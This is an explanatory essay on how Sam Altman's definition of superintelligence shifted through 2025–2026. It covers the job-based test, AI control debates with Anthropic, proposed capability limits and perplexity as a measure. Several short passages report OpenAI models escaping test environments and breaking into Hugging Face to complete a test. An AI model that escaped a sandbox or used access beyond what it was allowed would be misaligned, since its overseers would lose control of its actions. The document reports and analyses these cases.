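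There are many companies, and most people accept profit and growth as measures of their performance. In principle, an investor could put AI systems in charge of some companies and AI-assisted people in charge of others, then compare the results after several years. Experiments so far have been much smaller. In 2025 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, choosing stock and setting prices. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. A second round later that year, with newer models and better tools, went better. But without a second shop run by an AI-assisted person for comparison, even a large profit would not have shown whether the model met Altman's standard.

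Altman has thought about this job more than the other two, since it is his own. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), recorded that October, he told Tyler Cowen "shame on me" if OpenAI did not become the first big company with an AI chief executive. When Cowen suggested that he meant only parts of the company, Altman replied, "No, the whole thing." He found it useful to ask what would have to happen before an AI could run OpenAI much better than he does, and what stood in the way. He thought AI would be running 85% of a significant division within a few years.

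Cowen objected that a chief executive's public role matters more and more. Altman answered that he could stay on for the public part while the AI made the decisions. That arrangement would not meet his December definition, because a human and an AI would be sharing the job. He also told Cowen that people trust other people far more than they trust an AI, even when they shouldn't. A chief executive has to persuade staff, customers and investors, so a system that made better decisions but inspired less trust might do the job worse.

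Altman returned to the subject in the December interview, some time before he gave his definition. He said he would be thrilled to have an AI chief executive at OpenAI and would not fight it, but that humans would obviously have to govern it. He imagined a board made up of everyone in the world, which could instruct the AI and fire it. Human control of this kind is compatible with his definition, which only concerns how well the AI does the job compared with people. However, a board that kept overruling its AI chief executive could do the same harm as the doctors who ignored GPT-5.

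A laboratory's discoveries are easier to check than a president's decisions, though the value of some isn't clear for decades. AI already does much of the research work. For *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers, while a model from another company checked samples of the results. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone chose the question and set the rules for which studies to include. The head of a laboratory has to do that for hundreds of projects at once, as well as hire people, divide the money and decide when to give up on an idea. Altman said in December that models able to work out their own questions still felt further off.

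### Older definitions, and whether three jobs are enough

The mathematician I. J. Good gave a much broader definition in 1965. His "ultraintelligent machine" could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also requires a superintelligence to be far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking.

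Altman's definition is less demanding than Good's and Bostrom's in that the system has only three jobs to do and needs only to be better, not far better. A system could therefore meet it while writing bad poetry, which Good's definition would not allow. But Altman's definition is more demanding in another way, because he compares the system with people who have AI, while Good and Bostrom compare it with people alone. In the 2005 freestyle tournament, computers that were already a match for the best unaided players lost to human-computer teams. In the same way, a system could surpass every unaided person at everything and still fail Altman's test.

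On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2023, Altman said he would not call a system a superintelligence if it could not add significantly to scientific knowledge. That was a minimum requirement, and it did not compare the system with humans. By December 2025 he thought that people using the models had begun to make small discoveries, and he did not mind who got the credit. His new definition is stricter because the system has to run the laboratory by itself and do it better than a scientist with AI could. The laboratory example is also where the definition comes closest to Good's argument, since a system that ran an AI laboratory such as OpenAI's better than anyone else could would be well placed to produce its own successor.

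Each of the three jobs draws on many abilities at once, including judging character, understanding law and money, persuading people who want different things, and planning years ahead with poor information. Each also requires some learning on the job, since no one could brief a president on the first day about everything that will happen in the next four years. GDPval, with its well-specified tasks, leaves most of this out. This range of abilities is a reply to the objection that three very senior desk jobs are a narrow basis for a claim about intelligence in general, since they involve no nursing, carpentry or music and few people have ever held any of them.

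A weakness in the reply is that presidents and chief executives delegate. They do well partly because thousands of other people know law, engineering and medicine, so a system might run a company superbly without being better at engineering than the company's own engineers. It would need broad enough knowledge to tell good advice from bad in all these fields, but that is much less than surpassing the best humans in each.

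## What did Altman and OpenAI do with the definition in 2026?

### New Delhi, February

Altman changed his definition on 19 February 2026, in a speech to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*, he said that superintelligence "at some point on its development curve" would do a better job of running a major company "than any executive, certainly me", and would do better research than the best scientists. He dropped the presidency from his examples.

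The other changes matter more. In December Altman compared the system with a person who has AI to help, but in New Delhi in February he mentioned only executives and scientists. A system that could beat every chief executive working alone would meet the February version but might still fail the December one. Perhaps Altman assumed that executives now use AI. He also replaced running a whole laboratory with doing research, which is an easier test.

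In December, Altman defined a superintelligence as a system that does these jobs better than anyone. In the February speech, a superintelligence would reach that level eventually, perhaps long after it qualified as one.

Altman told the summit that "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, but two months earlier he had called superintelligence "a long way off". Both statements can be true if an early version doesn't yet have to outdo a chief executive. They are hard to reconcile under the December definition, because the earliest superintelligence would be the first system to pass the test, and a couple of years is not a long way off. So either Altman had loosened his definition or he had become much more optimistic in two months.

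Altman also said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. Because this claim is about total capacity, millions of copies of a competent but unremarkable system could make it true, even if none of them was fit to run a company.

### The policy paper, April

OpenAI's April paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" described superintelligence as AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". This definition again included the comparison with AI-assisted people, but no longer mentioned jobs.

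Without the jobs, the definition no longer specifies what the system has to be better at. If one task is enough, some existing software may already qualify. If the system has to be better at nearly everything, the definition is close to I. J. Good's from 1965, with the added requirement that the system outperform people even when they use AI. OpenAI also compared the system with the smartest humans, while Altman had compared it with any person who could do the job. These standards can be quite different, because the smartest people don't necessarily make the best presidents.

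OpenAI used the definition to argue for large changes in policy. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces the paper, starts from the claim that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" on the way to superintelligence. The company warned of systems that evade human control and of governments that use AI to undermine democracy. It also offered ideas for spreading opportunity, sharing prosperity and building resilient institutions, which it called early and exploratory. It promised people who would develop these ideas grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses.

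The comparison with an AI-assisted person is useful in a policy paper because it bears on a common answer to worries about jobs, which is to teach people to work with AI. That works as long as a person with AI does better than AI alone. Once AI does better alone, training no longer gives an employer a reason to keep a worker, although she may still find work where customers want a human being. Altman was cheerful about this in New Delhi. He said it would be "very hard to outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI models, but that people would always find new ways to be useful to each other.

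Critics mostly asked whether Altman could be trusted to carry out OpenAI's biggest promises, rather than challenging the definition. That is a fair question about a company that proposes policies for its own industry, but the answer doesn't affect whether superintelligence, as Altman defines it, would require them.

### "In the singularity", July

On the podcast Relentless in July, Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the singularity as the point when AI can improve itself, setting off rapid progress that people may struggle to control. Altman described it more loosely, as the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about at lunch "in a very not-serious way". He expected it to be "hugely positive".

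Even on ABC News' stricter explanation, this was not a claim that OpenAI had built superintelligence. The singularity is about how AI progresses, while the December definition is about how well a system does certain jobs. AI could speed up an AI laboratory's work for years while a scientist with AI help could still run the laboratory better than an AI system could.

Altman's timing was unfortunate, because OpenAI had revealed days earlier that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get what they needed to complete the test. Altman talked much more about control in the autumn. In September he told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train a system without a strong case that it would remain under human control.

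### Doing the job and holding the office, November

The December definition covers only whether an AI could do the president's job better than anyone, which would not give it a right to the office. Altman addressed that right in a post in early November 2026. Webindia123's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) reported that he wrote that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement should constrain AI progress. On 18 November he told the New York Times that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea". EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reported that he thought it could happen by accident or by design. He and Brockman agreed that handing over control would be wrong, but differed over the risks and the safeguards.

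A week later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They think people should drive much less once the cars are statistically safer than human drivers, and that it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse AI control once it is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters.

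Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026, Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to humans, much like Altman's laboratory example. In an essay that year, he imagined, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Altman attacked this kind of arrangement in his November post. But Amodei also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

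Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Amodei compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He had a mixed view of letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

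Amodei is right that governing differs from driving. Nearly everyone agrees on what good driving is, so if a self-driving car crashes less often than people do, that is a strong reason to let it drive. A president also has to choose between aims that voters disagree about, and being more skilled doesn't give an AI system the authority to make that choice for them. Amodei and Altman hardly differ on this point.

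The positions of companies and laboratories are harder to determine. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). The accusation has some merit in the case of Altman, who said in December 2025 that he would be thrilled to have an AI chief executive at OpenAI, provided humans governed it.

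A country could also keep a human president but lose control, if the president always followed an AI's advice because nobody in government could judge it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. The December definition might make such an accidental handover look like success, since a president who overruled a better system would be doing the job worse.

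### Limits on superintelligence, 30 November

Five days after the Axios report, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human capabilities grew. Before crossing each threshold, a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals are the ones people intend it to have, could be a problem, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the passage.

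In December 2025 Altman had defined superintelligence as a threshold for a system to cross. In 2026 it became a matter of degree, and people would choose how far beyond themselves to let AI go. The new version still compared AI with people, so it kept the earlier definition's problem of which AI those people may use. If human capabilities include what people can do with AI, each better model would increase them and could raise the limit.

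Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman had not said where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This goes too far as a criticism of the principle, since a limit that may rise later can still stop a laboratory today, but it is fair to the proposal as it stood, because without a number nobody could tell whether a laboratory had broken the rule.

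Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about progress he could slow. OpenAI answers that cautious laboratories will fall behind unless everyone follows the same rules. The company said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that this had hurt its competitive position. On the same day as the OpenAI post, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps are small, but they have specific durations, and Anthropic can take them without its rivals' agreement.

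### Perplexity as the measure

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had made the case for this eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He concluded that developers should compare how well their models predict, and base shared safety standards partly on the result.

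Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each step, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. (Models really work with tokens, which may be pieces of words.) Suppose that a model gives "really" a probability of 1/8, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/4. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these numbers:

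(2.08 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 3 = 1.39

The perplexity is *e* to the power of 1.39, or about 4, so the model's uncertainty is on average the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2. Its log-perplexity would be 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Perplexity itself therefore fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14%. Altman gave his New Delhi speech that February, so what he knew of the coming models may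 help explain why he had become more optimistic.

Perplexity avoids the worst problems of the job test. The right answer is already in the text, so a computer can mark every prediction, and nobody has to decide what makes a good president or wait four years for the result. But Altman and Brockman wanted limits relative to people, and a log-perplexity of 0.92 doesn't show how far a model is ahead of a person working with or without AI. They partly dealt with this by suggesting that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

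OpenAI's own scores show how loosely perplexity can track useful work. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, although almost three years separate them. Yet Altman had cited GPT-5.2's strong GDPval result in December 2025. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to reasoning and to training after the prediction stage, which perplexity doesn't measure. A laboratory could therefore stay below a perplexity limit and still build a system that was much better at a chief executive's job.

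Comparing laboratories is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, notes that two equally capable models can therefore get very different scores. Scoring per character would remove much of the problem, but the laboratories would still need a shared text that none of their models had seen. O'Shei's more serious objection is that perplexity can't show what an agent will do once somebody gives it access to other software. Mowshowitz accepts that the score is incomplete but still wants every laboratory to publish its own, even if at first people can only compare models from the same family. Published scores would have shown the acceleration of 2026 while it was happening, which is a good reason to publish them even if they make a poor limit.

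### "On the eve of the singularity", December

In a podcast the investment firm a16z released on 6 December, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", five months after saying we were in it. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) defined the word this time as the point where AI advances so rapidly that it transcends human control and comprehension. Altman was talking about models much smarter than people, and said it was hard to have an intuition about what they could do or how quickly.

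He also described the moment when "we push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human input) as still to come. If he meant the same thing in July and December, one of the two remarks was wrong. They are consistent if he meant in July that AI had begun to help build better AI, and in December that AI would soon do it alone and make the future unpredictable.

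Altman was not very confident that full self-improvement would go well for people, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. He admitted this was hard to accept for a "natural-born tech accelerationist". He didn't think the limits had to last forever, because he expected people to get smarter too. As they did, the limits would allow laboratories to build more capable systems, even though superintelligence would become harder to achieve under his December 2025 definition.
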